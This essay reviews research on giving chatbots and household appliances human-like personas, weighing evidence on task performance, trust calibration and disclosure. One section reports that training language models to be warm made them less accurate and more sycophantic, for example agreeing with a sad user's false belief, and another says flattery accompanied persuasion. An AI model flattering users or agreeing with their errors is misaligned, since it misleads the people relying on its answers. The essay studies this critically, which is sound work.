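In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 participants set a text chatbot's personality using eight sliders for traits such as decency, vibrancy and subservience. In three separate conversations, each participant sought help with stress before a deadline, talked through a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and worked out how to lead a difficult team. The researchers grouped the final settings and found that 58% of participants chose a thoughtful, engaged partner for the nightmare, and the same share chose a steady, polite helper for the team problem.

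People also wanted different personalities for the same task. On the deadline task, which the researchers classed as informational, 47% ended up with a warm and lively partner, and 38% with a calm assistant that was low on most traits except usefulness. A single fixed personality would have suited at most about half of them. The task is weak evidence about laundry, though, because its scenario describes someone who is anxious and sleeping badly. A quarter of participants also said the sliders made little difference.

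Culture may matter as much as the task. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment across several countries in which people sent more messages to a human-like chatbot than to a plainer one, with a small effect of *d* = 0.25. An exploratory analysis found that Brazilian participants became more engaged and more trusting, and were more likely to see the chatbot as a friend. The researchers conclude that such effects depend on culture as well as design. If they are right, a default tested on Americans, with or without a persona, could be wrong for users in Brazil.

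Díaz and colleagues at Google Research treat anthropomorphism as a hazard, meaning a condition that could lead to harm, rather than a harm in itself. They advise developers to identify each humanlike feature, measure the hazard it creates, and find the point where the hazard falls meaningfully while the product still does what users value. They recommend this over reducing humanlikeness across the board. For a talking refrigerator, that could mean keeping the jokes about leftovers but dropping the confident, chatty tone when it diagnoses a fault.

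This advice is sensible, but the study's interviews show how hard it would be to follow. Workers described pressure to adopt the technology with little or no guidance, and one engineer asked how anyone could write guidelines for human-like AI when nobody can define what it is to be human. Workers also noticed different problems depending on their jobs. Policy staff made 27 of the 35 remarks about abuse and fraud, while writers worried more about factual errors. One writer recalled an AI-generated suggestion for an article on cleaning a microwave's filter, which she said people can only throw away. If an appliance company leaves the decision to whichever team happens to be involved, it will probably miss hazards that other teams would have seen.

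Minimizers can also reply that deciding product by product still requires defaults. Every machine ships with some setting, and most makers will not run a study in every country before they choose it. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues recommend guaranteeing three traits (engagement, decency and usefulness) and leaving the more disruptive ones adjustable, which is a default with options. When a maker doesn't know how a persona will affect people, the plain setting looks easier to correct. Adding a character later would disappoint nobody, but judging by the Roomba owners, removing one might.

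That seems like a good reason to start with a plain design when there is no evidence about a particular product, but not a reason to keep it plain once someone has that evidence.

### Four questions that divide the views

Much of this disagreement is about facts. The useful experiment would compare two versions of one device that give the same answers and differ only in persona, and run long enough for the novelty to wear off. Defenders and minimizers would look mainly at the average result, while people who favor deciding product by product would look at how much it varies across tasks, users and countries. If a persona helped in one country and did equal harm in another, the average would be zero and a general default would be wrong in both places. If the result barely varied, people who favor deciding product by product would have little reason to object to a general default.

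1. **Does a persona make the device work better?** Minimizers should give ground if people complete more tasks with the character, or still choose it after several months when the plain version is equally easy to select. Defenders should give ground if people do no better with it and soon switch it off.

2. **Does a persona distort trust?** The issue here is trust calibration, or how well people's reliance tracks whether the device is right. It would count against personas if people accepted more wrong answers from the character, for instance about a clicking compressor. It would count against the minimizers if people caught errors equally often with both versions, or more often with the character because they took it less seriously.

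3. **Does a persona draw out private information?** More talking is not enough to show harm, since some of it may be useful or simply enjoyable. Defenders would have a problem if people told the character things the task didn't need and regretted it on learning where the information went. If people disclosed the same things to a plain voice, minimizers would have to direct their complaint at microphones and data storage.

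4. **Does a persona make manipulation easier?** Suppose both versions recommend the maker's overpriced detergent. If the character sells more of it to people who would have refused after seeing a fair comparison, the case for a plain default becomes much stronger. If both versions sell the same amount, or if people spot the sales pitch just as easily when Wanda delivers it, regulators should worry about the advertising and leave the character alone.

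## Whether a persona makes a device work better

"Works better" can mean that people get more done with a device, make fewer mistakes, or simply like it more. Enjoyment is a real benefit, but evidence that people enjoy a washing machine's persona doesn't show that it helps them do laundry. Researchers have measured enjoyment much more often than task performance.

### An anxious washing machine

The most direct test, *Exploring Anthropomorphism in Conversational Agents for Environmental Sustainability* (Giudici, Scherini and colleagues, 2025), took place in a smart-home laboratory in Milan. The researchers connected a real Bosch washing machine to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model. Participants imagined living in a house with solar panels, where it makes sense to run the wash when the panels produce the most power. The system used a solar forecast to recommend the best available time.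 If the user chose a time with less than 70% of the best slot's solar production, the system called the choice bad and suggested another. Once the user confirmed a booking, a smart plug started the machine.

Fourteen of the 26 participants chatted with "Washy", which spoke in the first person as the washing machine. The researchers' prompt described a caring but slightly anxious machine that gets stressed when people ignore its advice, feels relieved when they follow it, and is tired and irritable about extra work outside its regular hours. The other 12 chatted with an assistant that the prompt described only as friendly. Both versions could do the same things and had to answer in 50 to 100 words.

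Everyone did the same tasks, mostly by typing on a laptop. They booked a one-hour wash at the recommended time, tried to book another at a bad time such as 10 p.m., checked their bookings and started the machine. They filled in questionnaires before and after.

| Measure | Anxious machine | Plain assistant | *p* for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapport (out of 7) | 5.44 | 4.65 | 0.040 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 86.5 | 88.5 | 0.557 |
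| Self-efficacy (out of 7), before and after | 4.21, then 4.86 | 4.19, then 5.08 | 0.625 |

Self-efficacy here means people's confidence that they can save energy at home, and its *p*-value is for the difference between the two groups' gains. A *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions had the same effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05.

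People felt closer to the anxious machine, but they didn't rate it as easier to use or gain more confidence from it. The higher rapport score also partly just shows that the model followed its prompt, because the researchers had told it to be caring and one item on the rapport questionnaire was whether Washy was "warm and caring".

The result could also be due to chance. The study compared the two groups on six measures, and only the difference in rapport had a p-value below 0.05. If the persona had no effect on any of the measures, and the measures were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of at least one p-value below 0.05.

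The study had too few people for the lack of a statistically significant difference to show that the versions were equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in usability scores runs from about 9 points worse with a persona to about 5 points better.

The participants' comments are more informative than the scores. People who used the anxious machine called it "fun" and "cute", but found some of its replies "dramatic" or "weird", especially when they tried to book a bad time. Giudici and colleagues write that its anxiety could create social pressure and end up "guilt-tripping" the user, although some participants found this amusing. Others said the constant talk of stress became overwhelming.

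One participant looked up the bookings on the web page instead of asking the machine, because it already seemed stressed and a question might upset it more. The persona made the device work worse for that person, since the chat was meant to answer such questions. Other participants also skipped the chat, but only because the page was quicker.

This study is too limited to support a general conclusion about talking washing machines. The participants were students, colleagues and personal contacts of the researchers, with an average age of 26, and most of them already used ChatGPT several times a day. They spent only one session with the machine, so the study can't show whether owners would tire of a dramatic washing machine or grow fond of it. The persona was also specifically anxious, so the results are weak evidence about calm or deadpan personas.

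The plain assistant had some personality too. The researchers told it to be friendly, and the instructions shared by both versions said to "be sad" if the user insisted on a bad time. The study therefore compared a strong persona with a faint one, which would tend to shrink any benefit or harm it found. Both versions also had to use at least 50 words, so neither could give the one-line answer that many people would want from a washing machine.

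The biggest gap is in measurement, as the researchers report no task times or error counts. They also told people which kinds of slot to book, so the study couldn't show whether a machine with an anxious persona persuades anyone to run the wash at noon, which would be the best reason to build one.

### One group's significant gain is not a difference between groups

Giudici and colleagues also tested each group's gain in self-efficacy separately. The gain was significant with the plain assistant (*p* = 0.022) but not with the anxious machine (*p* = 0.069). They suggest that the plain assistant may therefore influence behavior more. That conclusion, which minimizers would welcome, doesn't follow from these results.

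Each of those tests compares one group's gain with zero, so neither shows whether the two gains differ from each other. Similarly, if the pass mark in an exam is 50, a student who scores 51 passes and one who scores 49 fails, even though they know about the same amount.

To compare the versions, we have to look at the difference between the gains and how uncertain it is. The plain group gained 0.89 points with a standard error of 0.36, and the persona group gained 0.64 with a standard error of 0.34. A standard error is roughly how much a result would vary if researchers repeated the study with new people. The calculation is:

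difference = 0.89 − 0.64 = 0.25

standard error of the difference = √(0.36² + 0.34²) ≈ 0.50

The difference is half its standard error and would have to be about twice its standard error to count as significant. This is where the 0.625 in the table comes from.

Participants' belief that their own actions help the environment rose by 0.40 points with the anxious machine and by only 0.03 with the plain assistant, but this difference isn't significant either (*p* = 0.284). Someone who favors personas would make the same mistake by citing it as evidence for the persona.

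It isn't certain that either chatbot raised anyone's confidence, because the study had no group that scheduled the wash with an ordinary timer. Participants had also just spent a session on energy saving, so they may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

### How much of the effect is liking?

The rapport gap in the washing machine study has a standardized effect size of about 0.86. But with groups of 14 and 12, a gap must reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were medium, about 0.5, the result would be significant only if the study overestimated the effect.

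A meta-analysis helps with this problem by averaging the effects found in many separate experiments. Klein (2025) used this method to study text chatbots in *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, because companies often add social cues to win users over and it was unclear whether, or when, this generally works.

Klein asks about social responses, meaning how people respond to a chatbot as if it were a social partner. A chatbot could seem warmer without helping anyone finish a task sooner, so even a large effect on social responses would not establish that cues make a device work better.

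Pooled averages can also mislead when they combine liking with performance. In a hypothetical meta-analysis, three quarters of the results measure liking, with an average effect of 0.40, and the rest measure performance, with an average effect of zero. The overall average would be 0.30, and a manufacturer could truthfully advertise that human-like design "improves outcomes". Showing whether a persona makes an appliance work better requires separate figures for task success, time and errors.

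Research on sales chatbots has a similar limitation. *A meta-analysis of the effect of chatbot anthropomorphism on the customer journey* (Yanxia, Shijia and Yuyang, 2023) combined 82 samples from 42 articles. It found that human-like chatbots improved customers' positive attitudes and behavior on the way to a purchase, but found no such effect on negative attitudes. The size of the benefit also depended on the result of the service, so it may not be possible to separate a character's appeal from whether the product did its job. A smoother path to a purchase also benefits the seller first and may not benefit the customer.

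Health chatbots are a better comparison in one respect, because their success doesn't depend on whether people like them. Someone can enjoy talking to a sympathetic health assistant and still not take their tablets. Qin (2025) reviewed research on how well these chatbots communicate and found too few studies of health outcomes to draw a firm conclusion about those outcomes.

### Living with Alexa

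Purington and colleagues published an analysis of Amazon Echo reviews in 2017. According to a summary by Giudici and colleagues, reviewers who personified the device more, by using the name Alexa and personal pronouns such as "she", also tended to be more satisfied with it, particularly in homes with several people.

The character may make people happier with the product, but it is equally possible that people who are happy with a speaker start calling it "she". The speaker's performance may also explain both their satisfaction and their choice of pronoun. If it keeps mishearing someone, that person will probably leave a bad review and call it "it".

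A more basic problem with using these reviews to defend personas is that all the reviewers had the same Amazon assistant, with the same name and much the same character, though they differed in how much they anthropomorphized it. We can't tell from the reviews whether the same people would have been less satisfied with a speaker that had no persona.

In *Once a kind friend is now a thing* (2019), Cho and colleagues followed eight households of first-time Echo users for 12 weeks, using diaries, surveys and interviews. According to Giudici and colleagues, people often treated Alexa as a friend or companion at first. They expected it to respond to their emotions, get to know them and hold deeper conversations. When it couldn't, they were disappointed, used it less and came to see it as a mere tool or part of the background.

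This fits the complaint that a human manner raises expectations the device can't meet. It also suggests that measuring rapport on the first day, as the Milan study did, may miss disappointment that develops later.

Still, eight households is a very small sample, and none of them had a speaker without a persona for comparison. People lose interest in many gadgets that have no persona, so the persona may not be why they lost interest in this one. Devices now converse better, so some of the disappointment may no longer apply, though the wish for a growing relationship will be harder to satisfy.

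The same outcome also matters less for an appliance, because it is not a problem if the owner of a washing machine comes to see it as a mere tool.

### Time, errors and attention

A persona can make a device less efficient simply by making its replies longer. The plain machine answered "When should I run the wash?" in 15 words, and the one with a persona used 29. At a normal speaking pace of 150 words a minute, the first reply takes about 6 seconds and the second about 12. Six extra seconds is trivial once, but people can't skim speech the way they skim a long text. The delay comes from the length of the reply, though, and a maker could write a character who is brief.

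Experiments on voice assistants often change so many things at once that the effect of the persona can't be isolated. In *Beyond Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 49 people used three assistants. The warm, competent one had clear audio and no added delay, and it repaired misunderstandings. The flat, emotionless one had background noise, a 4.5-second delay and no error repair. The irritated one had a 9-second delay and even worse audio. This design was reasonable for testing whether a user's voice reveals a good or bad experience, but if people prefer the warm assistant, it may be because they don't have to wait for its answers.

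Driving research is more useful here because researchers routinely measure performance, including how steadily people steer and how fast they react. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 32 drivers on public roads. Talking to Gemini Live, Google's conversational assistant, took about as much mental effort as a hands-free phone call, more than following directions on a screen and less than a demanding memory test. The effort didn't grow as conversations went on. Two of the five researchers work for Google, and the study didn't compare personas, but it gives a rough estimate of the effort that any kind of talk takes. If an assistant's small talk makes a conversation twice as long, the driver presumably has to keep up that effort for twice as long.

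*ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating the effects of conversation from those of character. Forty people drove in a simulator three times, once with no agent, once with a scripted agent and once with CARA, an agent that ran on ChatGPT. After each alarming event, such as a dog running into the road, both agents made the same sympathetic remark in the same voice. The scripted agent did nothing else, but CARA could also hold a free conversation whenever the driver said "Hey, CARA".

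| | No agent | Scripted sympathy | Sympathy and free conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in forward acceleration | 4.30 | 4.13 | 3.66 |
| Deviation within the lane | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Drivers who liked it best (of 39) | 12 | 2 | 25 |

Lower numbers in the top two rows mean steadier driving. People drove most steadily with CARA, and its advantage over each alternative was statistically significant on both measures. The scripted agent was nearly all persona, displaying feelings but performing no function. Drivers kept to their lane no better with it than with silence, and far more of them preferred silence.

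The experiment therefore suggests that the ability to converse, step 2 on the ladder, accounts for most of the effect. It can't prove this, because CARA's conversation was also warm, and Bond and colleagues didn't test a neutral agent that could converse. Some drivers asked CARA about its hobbies or whether it enjoyed its job, and one asked whether it could be less positive.

There is some evidence that emotional tone can affect performance. Bond and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Clifford Nass and colleagues in which drivers had fewer accidents and paid better attention when the car's voice matched their own emotional state. This partly supports the use of personas, since the tone of voice itself seems to have mattered. But it is a problem for a maker that gives a car one fixed character, because a voice that is always cheerful will suit a happy driver but not an upset one.

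*Conversational voice agents are preferred and lead to better driving performance* (2022) comes closest to testing a slightly friendlier manner. Twenty-four young people sat in a simulated car that drove itself most of the time but sometimes needed them to take over within 4.5 seconds. The researchers compared clipped announcements, such as "Exit ahead", with a conversational style, such as "We are entering a new road." They delivered each style through a voice alone and through a small humanoid robot. The urgent requests to take over had the same wording in every version.

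The conversational style didn't make people react significantly faster. With a voice alone, they took over in an average of 1.40 seconds with the conversational style and 1.46 with the clipped one. But they drove more smoothly afterwards with the conversational style on several measures, such as holding a steadier position in the lane at roadworks. The conversational voice was also the most popular version. It was the first choice of 11 participants, against 6 for the clipped voice. Some participants said the clipped style felt like being ordered about.

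This is the best evidence that a little friendliness can improve performance, but the benefit may have come partly from added explanation. The friendlier messages tended to be longer and sometimes explained more. At a stop sign, for example, the conversational version added that the car was waiting for others to go first.

The friendlier, conversational style also had a drawback. When the researchers paused the simulation and asked about the traffic, people who had been listening to that style answered fewer questions correctly. The researchers suspect that drivers who were comfortable with the agent relied on it to watch the road.

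## Whether a persona distorts trust

A passenger who relies on a car with a friendly voice to watch the road is making a mistake only if the car misses something. To judge whether a device's persona does harm, we therefore need to know how much people trust the device as well as whether they follow it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

### Trust and calibration

A simple way to put a number on trust calibration is:

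calibration = share of right answers followed − share of wrong answers followed

A user who followed every correct answer and ignored every incorrect one would score 100 points. A user who followed every answer would score zero, and so would one who ignored every answer, even though the first trusts the device completely and the second not at all.

Suppose an oven assistant gives 1,000 answers about temperatures and cooking times, and 900 of them are right. The figures below are invented.

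| | Plain version | Version with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 900 | 810 (90%) | 855 (95%) |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 100 | 40 (40%) | 60 (60%) |
| All answers followed, out of 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 915 (91.5%) |
| Calibration | 50 points | 35 points |

People trust the oven more when it has a persona, but their trust is less well calibrated. They follow its advice more often, which would probably look like a success in a customer survey, but they also act on 20 more errors.

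They act on 20 more wrong answers but also on 45 more right ones, so the persona does net harm only if the harm from acting on a wrong answer is more than 2.25 times the benefit of acting on a right one (45 ÷ 20 = 2.25). The harm and benefit might be about equal for cookies, but the harm is far greater for undercooked chicken.

Much of the research on personas measures only how much people trust a system, often by asking them. Fewer studies separately measure how people respond to the system's right answers and to its wrong ones.

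### Humanlike chatbots in ten countries

The largest test of whether human-likeness raises trust is *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, by Robin Schimmelpfennig and three colleagues at Google Research. It reports two experiments with a total of 3,500 people in ten countries.

In one experiment, 1,100 people chatted in their own language with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. About 68% rated it at least somewhat humanlike. When the researchers asked what made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well it understood their point of view, and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth, consciousness or a soul. This is a problem for persona minimization, because a plain device that converses quickly and fluently already has the features people mentioned most.

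In the study, 76.2% of participants said they would prefer a future AI system to be more humanlike than the one they had just used. Defenders of personas can fairly cite this, but the question mentioned no drawbacks. Participants also judged human-likeness largely by flow and speed, so some may have wanted a smoother conversation rather than a character.

The other experiment tested the effects of human-likeness on 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. It had a 2×2 design, meaning that the researchers set two features to low or high and tested all four combinations:

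- **Design characteristics:** the low setting had a robot emoji and quick, even, neutral replies. The high setting had a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal language, and replies that varied in length and speed.
- **Conversational sociability:** the low setting kept to facts and the task. The high setting was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style.

On a five-point scale, people rated the chatbot with both features set to high 0.386 points more humanlike than the one with both set to low. Either feature alone raised the rating by about 0.2 points. Neither made the chatbot seem significantly more competent or intelligent.

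Participants then played a trust game for real money. Each had 100 points and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return. For example, if a player sent 40, the player kept 60 and the chatbot received 120. If the chatbot returned half, the player finished with 120.

People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike chatbots (*d* = 0.002). An equivalence test ruled out a difference of *d* = 0.20 or more, so the experiment was large enough to show that any effect on this behavior was tiny, which the Milan washing machine study could not do.

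People sent more messages to the most humanlike version of the chatbot, which gave them more chances to disclose something. But that version also wrote more, which may have prompted longer conversations regardless of its persona.

The average may hide differences between countries. Brazilian participants trusted the humanlike versions more, but Japanese participants reported less trust in the chatbot, and less wish to use it again, when it had the humanlike design without the sociable conversation. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues rightly call these results exploratory. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so the study could reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.40 or larger. The country analysis also made 108 comparisons (six countries, three versions and six outcomes), so about five would look significant by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere.

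The bigger problem with applying this study to appliances is that the game tests whether charm makes people expect generosity from a self-interested partner, not whether they believe an oven's advice about cooking chicken. The researchers told players that the chatbot aimed to maximize its own points, so anyone who believed this had a good reason to send nothing, however charming Alex was. The game also had no right or wrong advice to follow, so it measured how much people trusted the chatbot but not whether their trust was well calibrated.

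The conversations were also typed, brief and about harmless subjects, and the model dates from August 2024. A voice heard in the kitchen every day for a year could have a different effect. Still, these results are strong evidence against the general claim that making a machine more humanlike makes people trust it more.

### Financial advice, voices and a car called Iris

Giving financial advice is closer to what an oven assistant does, because the user has to decide whether to follow a recommendation. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 people, mostly Americans, asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had a computer icon or a photo of a person, was called "bot#156" or "David", and wrote in a machine-like or friendly style.

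The friendly style made the chatbot seem more human by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, and the photo by 0.20. The name made a difference of only 0.01, so giving a washing machine a human name may do very little unless it also talks like a person. None of the eight combinations significantly changed people's trust in the chatbot's competence or goodwill.

People who saw the chatbot as more human did trust it more. Reani and colleagues conclude that anthropomorphism lowers perceived risk by increasing trust, but the experiment doesn't establish this because they could randomly assign only the chatbot's design, not people's impressions of it. Someone who likes chatbots might rate one as both more human and more trustworthy, whatever its design. Overall, people who saw the chatbot as more human rated its recommendation as slightly riskier. The reduction in perceived risk appears only when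 the analysis isolates the part of this relationship linked to trust in the chatbot's competence. The study also didn't establish whether the recommendation was good, so it can't show whether anyone's trust was misplaced.

Research on voice has a similar gap. Reani and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Cohn and colleagues that varied the wording and modality of a language model's answers. People who saw the system as more human thought its information was more accurate and worried less about the consequences of misinformation. These are again measures of trust, and the extra confidence would be an improvement if the information was accurate.

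In a 2014 study now mostly of historical interest, Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and some had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a human voice. People trusted Iris more than the nameless version and blamed Iris less for a crash that another driver had caused.

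Iris could talk and the nameless car couldn't, so the study doesn't separate the effect of a character from the effect of a voice. Iris also drove competently, so the extra trust may have been deserved. In 2014 few people had used a self-driving car or owned a talking speaker, so the participants' reactions to Iris are weak evidence about people who have lived with Alexa for a decade.

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies that compared a machine with a human partner who performed equally well. On average, people rated the machine as less competent (*g* = −0.46) and less likeable (*g* = −0.35) than the human. But they trusted it about as much, whether trust was measured by behavior (*g* = −0.02) or self-report (*g* = −0.11, not significant).

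So a machine can seem less likeable than a person without losing people's trust, which fits the trust game result. But these studies compared machines with humans, not devices with and without personas, and none used generative AI. Klein's meta-analysis compares chatbots with more and fewer social cues, but it doesn't measure calibration either.

### What people do with wrong answers

In the most relevant experiment, reported in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw neutral answers. The other saw the same answers rewritten with "Amazing question!" at the start, emotional words, emojis and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. Everyone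 could search the web or ask another AI system.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (odds ratio about 2.05, from a log-odds coefficient of 0.72, *p* = 0.030). For right answers, the odds ratio was about 1.93 (coefficient 0.66, *p* = 0.057).

Yazan and colleagues emphasize the wrong answers and conclude that warmth leads to overreliance, but their results fit better with warmth making people more inclined to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. The effects for right and wrong answers are nearly the same size. As in the washing machine study, one significant result and one that narrowly missed significance don't show that the effects differ.

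That can still damage calibration. To see why, apply these factors to users of the plain oven, who follow 90% of right answers (odds of 9 to 1) and 40% of wrong ones (odds of 2 to 3):

right answers: 9 × 1.93 ≈ 17.4, or about 95% followed

wrong answers: 0.667 × 2.05 ≈ 1.37, or about 58% followed

Calibration falls from 50 points to about 37, close to the invented figures for the oven with a persona. These users already follow nearly all the right answers, so a greater willingness to agree would mainly lead them to follow more wrong ones.

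The effect reverses for a suspicious user. Someone who follows 50% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would instead follow about 66% and 19%, so their calibration, the gap between the two rates, would rise from 40 points to about 47. If this pattern holds, a warm manner makes trusting households worse at using advice and skeptical ones better at it. A maker would need to know which kind of household it mostly sells to, and people who choose a talking oven are probably more trusting.

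The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for wrong answers runs from almost no change in the odds to nearly a fourfold increase. People who saw the warm answers weren't significantly less accurate overall. Participants also rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, at 4.78 out of 7 compared with 5.66 for the warm one, so the experiment tested only a moderate difference in warmth.

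Warmth didn't significantly change how often people checked the answers. That depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 people, 82 visited other websites for all six questions and 63 never did. Someone who is cooking probably checks less than someone sitting at a computer, so errors might be more likely to go unnoticed in a kitchen.

Describing a system as a companion seems to affect trust less than giving it a warm manner. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people short videos that presented language models as companions, tools or machines, while a control group saw no video. In their second study, 604 people then answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One self-contradictory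 answer stated that people could scuba dive at a sunken city and then that diving there was banned.

The companion video led people to credit language models with more mental abilities, but it didn't make them rely on Theta more. People in all four groups agreed with Theta about 75% of the time. By analogy, Amazon's comparison of Alexa+ to an "insightful friend" may change what customers believe about the assistant without changing how often they take its advice.

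The machine video did help with self-contradictory answers. People who had watched it agreed with 57% of them, compared with 62% across all the groups. Reminding people that a device is a machine may therefore help them notice errors that are visible in the answer itself.

Most errors aren't visible in that way. Across all groups, people followed 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Chen and colleagues had chosen questions that few people could answer unaided, so participants had little besides Theta's answers to rely on. The researchers didn't test whether the videos changed the gap between the two rates, so their study doesn't show how the companion label affects calibration.

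### Finding out that the device was wrong

People can learn when to doubt a device, but only if they find out about its mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with a language model that was always right for some of them and always wrong for others. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, so people did not learn to prefer the reliable model.

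This study compares assistants with different track records, not right and wrong answers from one device, but it still measures whether people rely more on the more accurate ones. It didn't vary the persona, but it helps identify which household tasks carry the most risk. An owner knows within seconds that a speaker has played the wrong song, but may never discover that the washing machine has the wrong electricity rate, because the error is hidden in a monthly bill. If a persona makes people more inclined to agree, it will do the most damage on tasks like this, where they are unlikely to notice a mistake.

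Two other results complicate the case for stopping at step 2 of the ladder. Conversations persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the answer did, so a plain device that converses already has much of the power to mislead that critics attribute to personas. People also followed language models 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers, even though no one had tried to make the models charming.

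Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, which is a reason for caution about a style like Alexa's Sweet. But an association in the transcripts doesn't prove that flattery caused the success, and a device can be cheerful without flattering anyone.

### A persona can change the answers too

The oven example assumed that both versions gave the same 1,000 answers. That assumption may be wrong, because training a language model to be warmer can also make it less accurate.

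In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and accuracy. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies, and tested each model before and after the training on general knowledge, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine.

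The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The increase was 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question, and 11.9 points when they said they were sad. In the paper's example, a sad user says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees. A household equivalent would be, "I've had an awful day. The chicken's done at 130 degrees, isn't it?"

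To check whether retraining itself had caused the increase in errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and unemotional. The change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warmth therefore seems to be responsible for the increase, though the cold and warm replies may have differed in other ways.

In the oven example, an increase of 7.43 points would mean about 174 wrong answers out of 1,000 instead of 100. If users of the persona still followed 60% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones, they would act on about 104 errors, compared with 40 for the plain version. They would also follow about 785 right answers, fewer than the plain version's 810, so the persona would lose its one advantage. Calibration would stay at 35 points because it measures how well users tell right answers from wrong ones, not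 how often the oven is right. A study that held the answers fixed, as Yazan and colleagues did, would not detect this problem.

This calculation is only an illustration, since the researchers didn't ask about cooking. They also used older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. A developer might avoid the loss by training a model to be both warm and accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

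A maker can also add a persona without retraining the model, by putting instructions in its prompt. When the researchers did this with three models, accuracy fell less, and less consistently, although one model did up to 14 points worse when users stated false beliefs. The risk to an appliance's accuracy therefore depends partly on how the maker adds the persona.

These results are a reason to check Amazon's claim that Alexa's styles change the tone without changing what the assistant can do. A company could sincerely make that claim and be wrong, because most of the warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics. A maker that ran only those tests would not notice a problem. A better check would be to ask the device the same cooking questions with the persona on and off, including some from tired users who already have a wrong answer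 in mind.

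## Whether people tell a device more when it has a persona

A user who tells the oven about an awful day before asking about the chicken is giving it information it doesn't need. This is often harmless, since people like to talk while they cook, and an oven that doesn't store the remark can't pass it on. Such a disclosure counts as overdisclosure only if the user would also object if they knew where the information goes.

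Most experiments measure disclosure, which is much easier to measure than overdisclosure. Researchers can count the words in an answer or score how intimate it is. To measure overdisclosure, they would also have to work out what information the task needed, tell each participant who would receive and keep the answer, and ask whether the participant was still willing to share it. The length of an answer is a poor guide to its risk, because someone can talk about tomatoes for five minutes at no risk but reveal a medical condition by saying "I'm out of insulin."

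People's own sense of how much they have said isn't reliable. In *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech*, Laban, George and colleagues (2020) had people answer personal questions from a human, a small humanoid robot and a Google Nest Mini speaker. In an experiment with 27 people, participants felt they had disclosed more to the robot than to the speaker (3.87 against 2.97 on a seven-point scale), but their answers averaged 46 words to the robot and 47 to the speaker. They may have told the robot more intimate things in the same number of words, or they may just have enjoyed the robot's company more.

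### Rapport or fear of judgment

Researchers have made opposite predictions about whether people tell a device more when it has a persona. Under the rapport hypothesis, people tell a humanlike device more because they feel close to it. Under the judgment hypothesis, they tell it less than they would a plain machine because a humanlike listener makes them worry about being judged.

The rapport hypothesis draws heavily on an experiment Moon published in 2000. According to *Alexa as an Active Listener* (Cho, Motalebi and colleagues, 2022), Moon found that people became more comfortable revealing intimate things to a computer that first revealed something about itself and moved gradually from superficial to personal topics. A washing machine might try this by reporting that its drum has been rattling, then asking how the user has been sleeping.

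The judgment hypothesis draws on a 2014 study by Lucas and colleagues. As *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* summarizes it, people were more willing to share personal information with a virtual interviewer when a machine was operating it than when a human was. This doesn't directly favor plain machines over charming ones. Everyone in the house knows that Wanda is a washing machine, so the hypothesis applies to Wanda only if a persona makes people fear judgment even though they know that nobody is there.

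Neither prediction has held up consistently. In Laban and colleagues' largest experiment, with 61 people, answers averaged 127 words to a human, 86 to a robot and 85 to a speaker. Fear of judgment evidently didn't make people say less to the human, although a longer answer can still leave out the embarrassing part. The robot gestured as it spoke and nodded as it listened, but answers to it were only about one word longer than answers to the speaker.

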